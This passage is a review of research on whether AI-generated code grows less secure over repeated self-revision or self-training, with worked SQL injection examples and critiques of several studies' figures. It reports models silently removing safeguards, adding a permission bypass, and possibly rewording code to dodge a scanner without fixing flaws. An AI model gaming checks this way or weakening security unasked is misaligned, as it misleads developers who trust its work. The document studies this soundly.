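# Security degradation when language models repeatedly revise or retrain on their own code

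## How a model revises its code and how it retrains on it

A large language model is a program that produces text, including source code, by predicting one small piece after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers use these models to write and revise code, and a growing part of what goes into a model is code that the same model wrote earlier.

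In self-refinement, a model repeatedly revises its own program, which a person or a script hands back to it, and its weights do not change. In self-training, developers retrain a model on its own outputs, usually after discarding some of them. A round is one revision in self-refinement, or one cycle of generating, filtering and retraining in self-training. The question is whether the code becomes less secure over successive rounds, meaning that an attacker can more easily make it do things its owner never intended.

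### One function, two versions

Take a function that looks up a user by name in a database. Here is one way to write it in Python:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

And here is another:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
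    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

Both versions send the database a command in SQL, the standard query language. The parameterised version uses a question mark as a placeholder and sends the name separately, as data. The concatenated version pastes the name into the command. The parameterised version is a secure idiom, a recurring safe way to write an operation.

A functional test calls the function on ordinary input and checks the answer. Look up "alice" and expect her email address; look up a name that is not in the table and expect nothing. Both versions pass. Now look up `' OR '1'='1`. The concatenated version sends the database this:

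```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The condition holds for every row, so the function returns some user's record even though the caller named no user. The parameterised version searches for a user with that exact string as a name and finds none. This attack is SQL injection, and a test that tries it is a security test. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) makes the same distinction, with functional tests failing on benign inputs and security tests on adversarial ones. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, because a tester who happened to include the surname O'Brien would find the flaw when the concatenated version crashed on the apostrophe.

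Pairs like this one are easy to build. For each of the 119 security-critical coding tasks in the benchmark *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution that passes every functional test but fails a security test. Models often write the insecure kind. When the team sampled single programs from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, about 81% passed the functional tests, but only about 50% passed the security tests as well. More than a third of the working programs were therefore insecure.

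### Self-refinement

The loop goes like this:

1. Start with a program, $P_0$.
2. Send it to the model with an instruction, such as "make this faster".
3. The model returns a revised program, $P_1$.
4. Send $P_1$ back with an instruction, get $P_2$, and carry on to $P_n$.

*Self-Refine* (2023) gave the revision loop a general form, with one prompt to write the first draft, one to give feedback on it and one to rewrite it. The same model does all three steps, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the method needs no fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights).

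Experiments differ widely in what the model sees at step 2. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten C and Java programs that had passed security review and asked GPT-4o to revise each one over ten rounds, under four kinds of instruction: improve efficiency, add features, improve security, or just improve the code. No one edited the code between rounds. One of the programs was a database access function much like the example above. Under vague prompts such as "Please improve this code", it had lost its parameterised query by round 2 and was building queries by concatenation by round 4.

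The model in that experiment got no outside information about its mistakes. By contrast, in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) ran a flaw detector on every draft and added its findings and all earlier attempts to the next prompt, for three rounds. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran functional and security tests on each draft and returned the failures to the model, with at most two revisions. All of these count as self-refinement, though fixing a list of known flaws is a rather different task from being told only to improve the code.

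Only the text of one program, sometimes with a record of earlier drafts, carries over from round to round. Any damage stays in that text, so a developer who discards $P_{10}$ and asks for a new lookup function gets it from the same model that existed before round 1.

### Self-training

Here the loop runs over many programs at once:

1. Sample many programs from the current model, $M_0$, for each of a set of programming problems.
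2. Apply a rule that keeps some and discards the rest.
3. Fine-tune on the programs that remain, which gives a new model, $M_1$.
4. Sample from $M_1$ and repeat.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a well-known example of retraining a model on its own code. Its training set for code had 2,342 introductory problems from a collection called APPS, each with test cases. In each round, the model generated 64 solutions per problem, roughly 150,000 programs in all, and the test cases determined which were correct. *UCoder* (2025) applied several such rounds to open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with three passes over the training data in each round.

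Suppose that in one round of the database lookup example, the model writes 64 solutions, of which 45 use a placeholder and 19 concatenate. This split is invented but plausible. When Datta and colleagues gave five open code models prompts that invite SQL injection, their detector passed 62% to 74% of the first attempts as secure. If all 64 solutions return the right email for "alice", all 64 go into the training set. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to write similar programs, even for tasks other than user lookups.

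The effects of training persist in the model's weights. Even if the 64 programs are deleted afterwards, they still influence the code the model writes for tasks outside the training set. Some variants carry over the dataset instead of trained weights. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model wrote short programs and predicted their output. Each round trained a new add-on to the original model on the growing pool of programs it had predicted wrongly, paired with the correct outputs from an interpreter. The difference may not matter much for security, since an insecure program that stays in the pool is used again in every later round of training.

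### Gates

The rule at step 2 of self-training is a gate that decides which programs go on to the next round. A test gate accepts a program if and only if it passes its functional tests. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) defines it as a function that equals 1 if program $x$ passes every unit test for task $t$, and 0 otherwise. The definition does not mention how $x$ builds its queries.

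An external gate accepts or rejects outputs by a rule that does not depend on the model being trained. Compilers and fixed test suites are examples. A self-gate uses the model's own scores instead, so its standard can shift as the model changes.

Self-refinement can also have a gate, although Shukla and colleagues used none, so every revision became the next input. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compares each proposed revision with the current program and accepts it only if it passes four checks: the tests still pass, a scanner finds no new flaws, the change is not too large, and a list of security-critical elements is intact. If the revision fails, the model tries again, and after enough failures the current program is kept. A rejection therefore leaves the program unchanged, whereas in self-training it only removes one program from a large batch.

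A gate can't filter out flaws that its rule doesn't check for. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model reaches the correct answer, 45, even though one line of its solution states that 9 × 5 = 50. A gate that checks only final answers keeps that solution, and the model trains on the false line. Similarly, the concatenated lookup function returns the right answer for "alice" but uses a method that shouldn't be copied.

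### Counting vulnerabilities

To show that security fell, a researcher has to count flaws before and after revision or retraining. Researchers usually name these flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of flaw a number (SQL injection is CWE-89). *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on code models and security, puts the catalogue at more than 940 categories, and no study of generated code covers more than a fraction of them.

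Flaws also differ in how much harm they allow. Many researchers, including Shukla and colleagues, grade them critical, high, medium or low, following the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Results depend on which grades a study counts. Chen and colleagues counted flaws of every severity in one experiment but only critical and high ones in others, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results.

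Finding the flaws is the harder part. The tool that needs the fewest resources is a static analyser, a program that scans source code for known flaw patterns without running it. Its typical error is missing a flaw. Peng and colleagues show why with a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, for careless checks on web addresses. The rule matches a few specific string operations, so it misses the same careless check written slightly differently. It also flags one check that is safe.

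An analyser can also miss security problems when a revision deletes code. In one case, a user told the model to simplify some database code, and the model removed a function that validated user input. The query was still parameterised, so neither CodeQL nor a second analyser, Semgrep, reported anything new. Chen and colleagues use the term "latent security degradation" for cases like this, where a revision removes or weakens defensive code without triggering any analyser rule.

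Another option is to have a language model review the code, and here the typical error runs the other way. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked a random sample of generated programs by hand and compared the verdicts of three static analysers and two language models. They describe the sample as 44 programs, though their published counts add up to 42, half of them vulnerable:

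| Reviewer | Type | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | Safe programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | static analyser | 2 | 0 |
| Bearer | static analyser | 9 | 6 |
| Bandit | static analyser | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | language model | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | language model | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so it caught all the vulnerable ones. Qwen reported that a program leaked secrets through logging, but that program did no logging. The sample is small and comes from one modest model, and newer reviewers may well do better, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

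Chen and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for latent degradation, and they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. They compare the number of problems it reports in the final program with the number in the original, so that a constant bias cancels. This helps less if the model raises more false alarms on longer programs and the programs grow over the rounds.

Dai and colleagues judged the other methods against manual review by an expert, but manual review is slow, and people overlook flaws in code that works. Shukla and colleagues cite a user study by Perry and others in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code and often rated it secure, though the participants were not security reviewers. Datta and colleagues had to sort 1,404 outputs per model into complete code and everything else. They judged hand-labelling infeasible and used GPT-4o instead.

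The remaining method is to run the program and attack it. Peng and colleagues' tests for SQL injection check whether the data in the database is still intact after the attack, regardless of how the programmer wrote the query. A failed test is good evidence of a flaw, though Liang and colleagues note that a test can also reject a safe program that behaves differently from what the test's author expected. More often, unsafe programs pass, because a test tries only the attacks someone thought of. Liang and colleagues held back a second set of tests with different attacks and edge cases. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed the hidden ones. One of the failures was on a SQL injection (CWE-89) task.

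Whichever method researchers use, useless code scores well if they measure only security. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a security technique reduced a program to its imports and a function header, leaving nothing for a scanner to flag. To account for this, Liang and colleagues sort programs into four states by whether they work and whether they are secure, so the concatenated lookup counts as working but insecure, and an empty function as secure but not working. Datta and colleagues used a blunter rule, marking anything other than complete code as insecure.

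### The question for each loop

Several teams have measured how a program's security changes during self-refinement, using one of two kinds of count. Chen and colleagues call a chain of revisions degraded if the final version has more vulnerabilities than the original, and report the share of chains that degrade. Datta and colleagues label each program secure or insecure before and after each round. They count repairs, where a round turns an insecure program secure, and regressions, where it does the reverse. A program that goes from one flaw to three counts as degraded under the first method but as unchanged under the second, because it was insecure throughout.

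Self-training may change how a model tends to write code. To test this, researchers could give $M_0$, $M_1$ and each later model the same prompts, then measure whether the share of insecure programs rises and whether parameterised queries become rarer. No published study appears to have done this over repeated rounds. The existing evidence is indirect. It comes from research on model collapse, the progressive loss of quality and of rare outputs when models train on earlier models' outputs, and from research on training data in general. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers and lists the quality of training data as one contributor to defects in generated code, alongside model design, prompting and several others.

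Security results for self-refinement do not show how a model will fare under self-training, or vice versa. A model might always use parameterised queries in new programs but replace them with concatenated ones when told to simplify. Ten rounds of self-refinement with that instruction would make its code less secure, while self-training on its new programs would give it no concatenated queries to learn from. Another model might repair every flaw that a scanner reports. It would do well at self-refinement with a scanner, but could still write less secure code after retraining on unscanned output.

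## The case that repeated revision makes code less secure

Suppose a developer gives a model the parameterised lookup function and asks for a simpler version, then a faster one, then one that sorts its results, without ever mentioning injection. If the first revision concatenates the name into the query, the developer is unlikely to notice, and the second revision will start from that unsafe version instead of the original.

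Repeated revision may make code less secure because people usually notice when a revision breaks a feature, but can miss a missing safeguard until someone attacks. If each revision has a probability $p$ of adding a flaw that stays, the chance of at least one flaw after $n$ rounds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% per round, the chance is about 40% after ten rounds, so a model that writes fairly secure code could still be a poor choice for ten unsupervised revisions.

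However, the formula assumes that revisions never remove flaws. A model might remove flaws as fast as it adds them, in which case the total would not grow. Showing degradation therefore requires showing that revisions add more flaws than they remove, not just that they sometimes add flaws.

### Ten rounds on vetted programs

The ten vetted programs that Shukla and colleagues gave to GPT-4o covered jobs such as password hashing, packet processing and file handling. Ten rounds under each of the four kinds of instruction produced 400 revised programs. (They do not say which version of GPT-4o they used.) After every round they ran static analysers and reviewed the code by hand. In all they found 387 distinct vulnerabilities:

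| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Of these, critical | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | concurrency (30.4%) |
| Improve efficiency | 124 | 37 | memory safety (42.7%) |
| Just improve the code | 67 | 14 | input validation (29.8%) |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | cryptographic errors (21.1%) |

The average number of vulnerabilities per program also rose, from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. According to the abstract, critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds.

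One of their cases shows how the damage can build up. It began with a C function that allocated memory safely and an instruction to make the function more efficient.

- In round 1, the model removed the bounds checks. Each check costs a little time, and as long as every caller asks for a sensible amount of memory, nobody will miss them.
- By round 3 it was reusing memory in unsafe ways. Reuse saves the cost of a fresh allocation, but one part of a program can then read or overwrite what another part left behind.
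- By round 5 it had added static buffers, fixed blocks of memory that every call shares. Two threads that call the function at the same moment can corrupt each other's data.
- By round 7 it had written its own memory pool, with several use-after-free flaws. In a flaw of this kind, the program goes on using memory that it has already given back, and an attacker who controls what fills that memory next can sometimes take over the program.
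- By round 10 the code relied on complicated pointer arithmetic that risked buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block.

All of these are recognisable optimisations that a C programmer in a hurry might make on purpose. They also get harder to undo. Restoring the bounds checks after round 1 would have taken a few lines, but by round 7 restoring them would not have fixed the use-after-free flaws.

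The program became more secure overall in only 27% of the rounds with a security instruction. Most of these were among the first three rounds, when the model added input validation and checks for null pointers. In later rounds it replaced standard cryptographic library calls with its own versions, added multiple layers of encryption and used outdated ciphers. Perhaps the model had already made the easy fixes and, still under instruction to improve something, changed code that was fine.

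### Problems with the counts

The 37.6% figure is best left out of any argument. It appears only in the abstract, which does not say what the increase is measured from. It can't be measured from the original programs, because they had no known vulnerabilities and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The baseline may be round 1, but Shukla and colleagues do not report the number of critical vulnerabilities in each round, so readers cannot check.

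The averages are also hard to reconcile with the total of 387 "distinct" vulnerabilities. Each round produced 40 programs. If programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in rounds 1 and 2, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10, the sum over all 400 is about 1,850, nearly five times that total. Most likely, the averages count a flaw in every round it survives and the total counts it only once, but the paper does not confirm this.

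On that reading, a late program contains an average of 6.2 flaws, and growth slows over the rounds. A typical program gained about two flaws in the first round or two, 2.6 more by the middle rounds and 1.5 more by the late ones. Shukla and colleagues instead conclude that vulnerabilities accumulate faster in later rounds. They would be right if the averages counted only new flaws, but then the total should be close to 1,850. The difference matters for their advice to allow at most three rounds in a row without human review. If the first rounds add the most flaws per round, most of the fastest growth would happen within that limit.

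A smaller problem is the paper's significance test. The paper reports F(9, 90) = 14.32 from a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a test that allows for the same program appearing in every round. With ten programs and ten rounds, the second number in the brackets should be 9 × 9 = 81, and with 40 chains of revisions it should be 9 × 39 = 351. Ninety would be right for ten groups of ten unrelated programs. The text also gives an effect size of 0.42, but the sums of squares in the appendix work out to 0.59. The published p-value is therefore unreliable, though the rise from 2.1 to 6.2 is large and a correct test might well find it significant too.

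The most serious gap is that the experiment had no control group. Over ten rounds of instructions to add features to the token-checking program, the model added caching, support for several protocols, persistent storage, password recovery and multi-factor authentication. A human programmer adding the same features would probably have introduced some vulnerabilities as well. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% rise in code complexity was associated with a 14.3% rise in vulnerabilities, so part of the increase they measured may simply reflect more complex programs. Later rounds still had more vulnerabilities after they adjusted for complexity in a regression, but the regression treats the 400 programs as independent, when nearly all of them are revisions of another program in the set.

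The starting code also had no known flaws, so the count could only stay level or rise, and even random edits would have pushed it up. The team recorded whether each program still worked but did not publish the results, so some of the flawed programs may be broken ones that a developer would have thrown out anyway.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o, working alone on clean code, added serious vulnerabilities under every kind of instruction, but it cannot establish how much worse that is than the alternatives.

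### Chains that ended worse than they began

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with different programs and a different way of counting vulnerabilities. They used 24 Python and Java programs of 25 to 392 lines, each with its own test suite, and the same four kinds of instruction. They had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o revise each program for ten rounds under each kind of instruction, for a total of 96 chains. They counted vulnerabilities of every severity with Semgrep. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start.

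The kind of instruction mattered here too. Requests for features made 52.8% of chains worse, vague requests 44.5%, requests for speed 38.2% and requests for tighter security 28.6%. In both experiments, feature requests had the worst results and security requests the best, though the order of the other two differed. This agreement is probably the best evidence that the effect is real for GPT-4o, because the teams used different programs and different counting methods.

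The exact percentages look unreliable. The paper reports an overall rate of 43.7%, but with 24 chains for each of the four kinds of instruction, the overall rate should equal the average of the four rates, which is 41.0%. None of the four rates is a possible share of 24 chains, either. For example, six chains would be 25% and seven would be 29.2%, with nothing in between. Repeated runs might explain this, but the paper mentions none. It seems safest to say that roughly two in five chains got worse.

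The team then repeated the experiment with 96 chains on each of three other models: GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025; the September 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5; and DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed through an undated model name. This time they counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

| Model | Chains that ended worse | Single revisions that raised the count | Average change per chain |
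|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | 3.1% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 1.9% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | 3.4% | −0.13 |

These figures come from a narrower count than the 43.7%, so the drop doesn't show progress between generations of models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all three models show degradation, and some chains did get worse with each model. But the average barely changed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell with DeepSeek-V3, so other chains must have improved enough to offset the ones that got worse. The paper does not report how many improved. Without that number, the share of chains that got worse is weak evidence of a general decline, because a model that added and removed flaws at random would also make some chains worse.

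The middle column also suggests that later revisions removed many of the new flaws. For DeepSeek-V3, the flaw count rose in 3.4% of 960 revisions, or about 33, yet only four of its 96 chains ended with more flaws than they started with. A few chains may have had several rises, and some rises may have followed earlier drops, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The simple formula above does not account for flaws being removed in later revisions.

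Database code was the weakest area for two of the models, with 21.2% of GPT-5-Nano's chains and 18.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's getting worse. For Claude, that is three of sixteen chains, and the average number of vulnerabilities in its database programs still fell by 0.31.

Defenders of the degradation view can fairly reply that Semgrep misses deleted safeguards. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review GPT-5-Nano's unprotected chains for latent security problems, it reported more at the end than at the start in 12.5% of chains. That is slightly higher than Semgrep's rate but does not suggest widespread hidden degradation. The same reviewer reported an increase in *reliability* problems in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains across the three models, which readers could easily mistake for a security result. These problems include unimplemented methods, resource leaks and broken interfaces, many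 of which would not help an attacker.

### Why security might lose out

Chen and colleagues call the cause "specification drift". In each round, the model has to keep the code working, fast, maintainable and secure. If security is only requested in the prompt, or not specified at all, nothing prevents a revision from weakening it slightly to improve one of the other qualities. The next revision starts from the less secure code and may weaken it further.

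In one of their examples, a model asked to improve performance replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded every error. In another, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and created a path around the permission checks. Both times the model did what the user asked, but the user had not said what to keep.

The ranking of instructions also fits the explanation that competing goals degrade security, since feature requests did the most harm and security requests the least. But competing goals are a poor explanation for the 28.6% of chains that got worse under security instructions, where security was the goal. The overengineering that Shukla and colleagues describe seems a more likely cause in those chains. The amount of rewriting explains little, since the correlation between lines changed and degradation was between 0.07 and 0.16 for every kind of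 instruction.

Neither team varied the number of competing goals while holding everything else constant, so specification drift remains a plausible guess. Chen and colleagues found that enforced constraints reduce the damage, but blocking bad revisions would help regardless of their cause.

Flaws may also spread by imitation, if a model given a draft with insecure code writes more of the same. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this. They showed six models 200 real C or C++ functions, in either the vulnerable or the patched version, and asked for a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. The dated versions among the six models run from November 2024 to May 2025. Models shown the vulnerable version were not significantly more likely to produce vulnerable code, so imitation is probably not the main way flaws spread. The experiment is weaker evidence about flaws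 that persist, because a model revising a program can leave a flaw in place without copying it.

The same survey adds no independent support for the degradation view. Wu and colleagues write that iterative refinement amplifies vulnerabilities and promise to demonstrate it, but they take the claim from the paper by Shukla and colleagues, and neither of the experiments they point to has a model revise its own code. One is the imitation test. In the other, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on internet comments, with worrying results. The models then wrote vulnerable code 16% more often in relative terms after ordinary comments and 34% more often after toxic ones.

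### The same program in one step or three

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) provide at least part of the missing comparison in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. They rewrote 792 coding tasks, each with functional and security tests, as conversations with three instructions. In expansion tasks the user asks for more functionality at each step, in editing tasks the user changes their mind, and in refactoring tasks the user asks for tidier code. The last instruction always leads to the same program as the original single prompt, so the same tests apply to both, which answers the objection about bigger programs.

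The team tested 32 models, from a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to an August 2025 version of GPT-5. Almost all of the stronger ones did worse over three steps. On expansion tasks, the share of Claude Opus 4's (May 2025) programs that were both working and secure fell from 51.9% to 30.8%. GPT-5 lost between 21 and 27 percentage points when it ran inside a coding agent, software that lets a model edit files and run commands.

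Most of that loss is unrelated to security, because most of the extra failures are programs that do not work. To isolate security, the last row for each model below gives the share of working programs that were insecure, calculated from the two published rates above it.

| | Single prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4:** working and secure | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
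| working but insecure | 12.7% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| insecure share of working programs | 20% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| **GPT-5:** working and secure | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| working but insecure | 10.9% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| insecure share of working programs | 17% | 25% | 26% | 19% |
| **GPT-4o:** working and secure | 42.7% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 35.6% |
| working but insecure | 8.9% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
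| insecure share of working programs | 17% | 28% | 30% | 22% |

For expansion and editing, a working program was clearly more likely to be insecure if the model had built it in three steps. For refactoring, using three steps made little difference with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and somewhat more with GPT-4o. However, the working programs in each column come from partly different tasks. If the tasks that still yield working programs after three steps are harder to do securely, the insecure share would rise without any change in how the model writes code.

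Rawal and colleagues also tested whether long conversations caused the decline. They kept three steps but replaced the first two with unrelated tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) then produced working and secure code 58% of the time, about the same as its 56.8% with a single prompt. In real expansion tasks, its rate was 38.7%. Putting all three instructions into one long prompt gave 51.8%. The decline therefore seems to come from building on earlier drafts, as the degradation view predicts.

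Many coding tools have the model write only the changed lines (a diff) instead of the whole program. On editing tasks, all six models the team tried produced more working but insecure code when they wrote diffs. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 16.0% to 19.8%. On expansion tasks, 35.5% of o4-mini's programs were working and secure when only the final instruction included a security reminder, compared with 30.6% with no reminder and 32.3% with a reminder in every instruction. The team found cases where models got the security logic right early on, then reworked it when the reminder was repeated and introduced new errors. This looks a lot like what happened to GPT-4o under repeated security instructions.

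The evidence for longer conversations is thin. On 50 tasks, o4-mini's rate of working and secure programs fell from 54% with a single prompt to 48% with three steps, 42% with five, and 38% with both seven and ten. Two other models declined more slowly. Each task accounts for two percentage points, and the figures again don't separate broken programs from insecure ones. The team scored only the final program, so the benchmark can't show when a flaw appeared or whether the model introduced flaws and later fixed them.

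All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest one with a dated version that any of these teams had revise code is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. One comparison suggests that better models still lose about as much when the work comes in steps. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by almost nine percentage points on single prompts. When the work came in steps, GPT-5 lost 16.5 points on expansion against GPT-4o's 16.0, and 11.4 on editing against 13.3, while both lost 7.1 on refactoring.

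## The case that repeated revision makes code more secure

In most of the experiments above, nobody told the model what was wrong with its code. Suppose instead that a scanner reports SQL injection on the line of the lookup function that concatenates the query, and a developer pastes that report into the next prompt. The fix takes two lines, and even the weaker code models can write it, since they write a secure query on most first attempts.

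The case for revision is that a model told which flaw to fix usually removes more flaws than it adds. Individual revisions can do harm, but if a round repairs eight programs in a hundred and breaks one, there is still a net gain of seven.

### Repairs, regressions and net gain

Datta and colleagues tested this on 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages, covering 50 weakness classes. The tasks come from a corrected version of CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. The correction removed tasks that required insecure code, and it removed names and comments that revealed the flaw. Five open code models from 2023 and 2024 wrote a program for each task and then revised it three times. Each revision prompt included the earlier attempts, the detector's findings, and a short hint about every flagged weakness class, and it asked for small, targeted changes.

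The team turned its counts of repairs and regressions into rates. Let $N$ be the number of tasks, and let $y_{i,j}$ be 1 if program $j$ is insecure after round $i$ and 0 if it is secure. Then

$$\text{Repair}_i = \frac{\#\{j : y_{i-1,j}=1,\ y_{i,j}=0\}}{N} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{Regression}_i = \frac{\#\{j : y_{i-1,j}=0,\ y_{i,j}=1\}}{N} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{NetGain}_i = \text{Repair}_i - \text{Regression}_i$$

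Both rates use all $N$ tasks as the denominator, so the net gain of a round is simply the change in the share of secure programs:

| Model | Secure at first | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Secure at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 72.86% | +7.34 | +2.63 | +1.64 | 84.47% |
| Codestral (22B) | 71.94% | +7.55 | +1.92 | +1.35 | 82.76% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 71.01% | +6.41 | +1.35 | +1.22 | 79.99% |
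| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 69.59% | +5.48 | +1.71 | +0.64 | 77.42% |
| OpenCoder (8B) | 68.30% | +3.21 | +0.71 | +0.29 | 72.51% |
| Average | 70.74% | +6.00 | +1.66 | +1.03 | 79.43% |

Every model improved in every round, but the gains shrank. Round 1 removed a net fifth or so of the insecure programs, round 2 removed 7% of those that remained, and round 3 removed 5%. The flaws that survive a first report seem to be harder to fix.

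Datta and colleagues plot repairs and regressions separately in a graph but give only rough values in the text. In round 1, Qwen2.5-Coder repaired nearly 8% of all its programs and broke fewer than 1%. By round 3, regressions had risen to around 1–2%. With an average net gain of 1.03 points, that implies repairs of 2–3%, so new flaws cancelled about half to two thirds of the repairs.

Much of that harm looks avoidable. Revising a program that already counts as secure can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. The team therefore recommends one round by default and further rounds only for programs that are still insecure. It also suggests stopping once regressions are nearly as common as repairs.

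### One detector for feedback and scoring

One objection is that the same detector supplied the feedback and scored the result. It matches code against a list of insecure patterns, so a model could pass by rewording a line without fixing the flaw. Some of the 8.69-point gain may come from such rewording, but the experiment used no second detector or attack tests, so we can't tell how much.

There are two reasons to doubt that dodging the scanner's patterns explains most of the gain. First, dodging a pattern is usually easier than fixing a flaw, so if the models had mainly been dodging, few programs should have failed by round 3. About a fifth still did, although that figure includes outputs that were not complete code. Second, in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, more than four in five of the programs that passed the visible tests also passed the hidden ones. The comparison is loose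 because their models saw test failures rather than scanner reports.

A less obvious problem is that the scoring counts anything other than complete code as insecure. The first prompt was the benchmark's task description, word for word, while the revision prompt added an instruction to return only code. If a model first surrounded a safe program with explanation and then dropped the explanation in round 1, the change would be scored as a repair even though the program had no flaw. Datta and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and most of the gain occurred in round 1.

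They ran no functional tests either, so a revision that removed a risky feature would count as a repair even if the user had asked for that feature.

### What the report tells the model

Experiments with a different analyser, CodeQL, also suggest that revision makes code more secure. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, had eight models write Python programs for three benchmarks. The models ranged from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team scanned the programs and gave each model one chance to fix the flaws CodeQL found. The feedback was either the raw CodeQL message, an expanded version in which GPT-4o explained the flaw and suggested a fix, or an explanation the model wrote for itself.

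The clearest results are for 321 CyberSecEval tasks, which derive from real open-source code. Each of these tasks targets a particular flaw, but programs often contain others too. Averaged over the eight models, the rates were:

| Feedback | Programs with any flaw | Programs with the targeted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Raw CodeQL message | 29.4% | 12.2% |
| Explained by GPT-4o | 30.0% | 13.5% |
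| Explained by the model itself | 30.6% | 12.7% |

All eight models improved on both measures with all three kinds of feedback. GPT-4o improved the most with the raw message, which cut its share of flawed programs from 37.7% to 20.2%. On average, the raw message reduced the number of flawed programs by about a fifth, much like the first round in the previous experiment. This agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different analysers and mostly different models. But CodeQL again both supplied the feedback and scored the results, so the objection about scoring still applies.

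The results for the other two benchmarks also favour revision on average, but some of them are impossible. On one, 9.7% of GPT-4o's programs still had the targeted flaw after raw feedback, while only 6.8% had any flaw. The other has similar contradictions, and on it five of the eight models ended up with more flawed programs after working from their own explanations. If the numbers were more reliable, this would be a good reason not to leave a weak model to diagnose itself.

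One case shows why CodeQL's report alone may not be enough. The task was to unpack an archive into a folder. An attacker can start a file's name in the archive with `../` so that the file lands outside the folder. CodeQL reported where the flaw was and that users could influence the path. The model then tidied the file names and removed leading slashes, which looks like a fix but lets `../` through. When given GPT-4o's explanation, the model added a check that each file would end up inside the folder, which blocked the attack.

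Yet the table shows no average benefit from explanations. Yan and colleagues suggest that weaker models followed only part of the longer instructions, since programs on these tasks often had several flaws. They checked the quality of GPT-4o's explanations on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, so poor explanations could also explain this result.

### Old flaws in the prompt

A repair prompt usually contains the code that needs repair, and sometimes every failed attempt before it. If models imitated the insecure code in the prompt, that would work against the feedback.

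Wu and colleagues tested whether models copy vulnerabilities from an example and found no significant copying. A model judge checked each newly written function for the example's weakness class and found it 48.7% of the time when the example was vulnerable and 45.4% of the time when the example was patched. The increase ranged from 1.0 percentage point for GPT-4o to 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues conclude that models resist picking up vulnerabilities from a single example.

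That is a little too strong. With 200 functions in each group, a difference has to be roughly ten points to reach significance, so the test could easily miss a smaller effect. All six models also moved in the same direction. False alarms from the judge would make any real difference harder to detect, and they may be common, since it finds the example's flaw in almost half of a set of unrelated functions.

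The published counts don't match the reported gap of 3.3 points either. For the average model, the flaw appeared in 47.8 functions only after the vulnerable example and in 31.2 only after the patched one. The difference is 16.6 functions in 200, or 8.3 points.

The experiment makes a very large copying effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. For repair loops, Datta and colleagues' results are probably more reassuring, because their models improved while they could see all their failed attempts.

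### Five repairs on cloud configurations

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) contains the most detailed record of a longer repair loop. It studies Terraform, a language developers use to describe the servers, storage and networks they want from a cloud provider. A scanner called Checkov runs numbered checks on each resource in the description, such as whether a storage bucket encrypts its contents.

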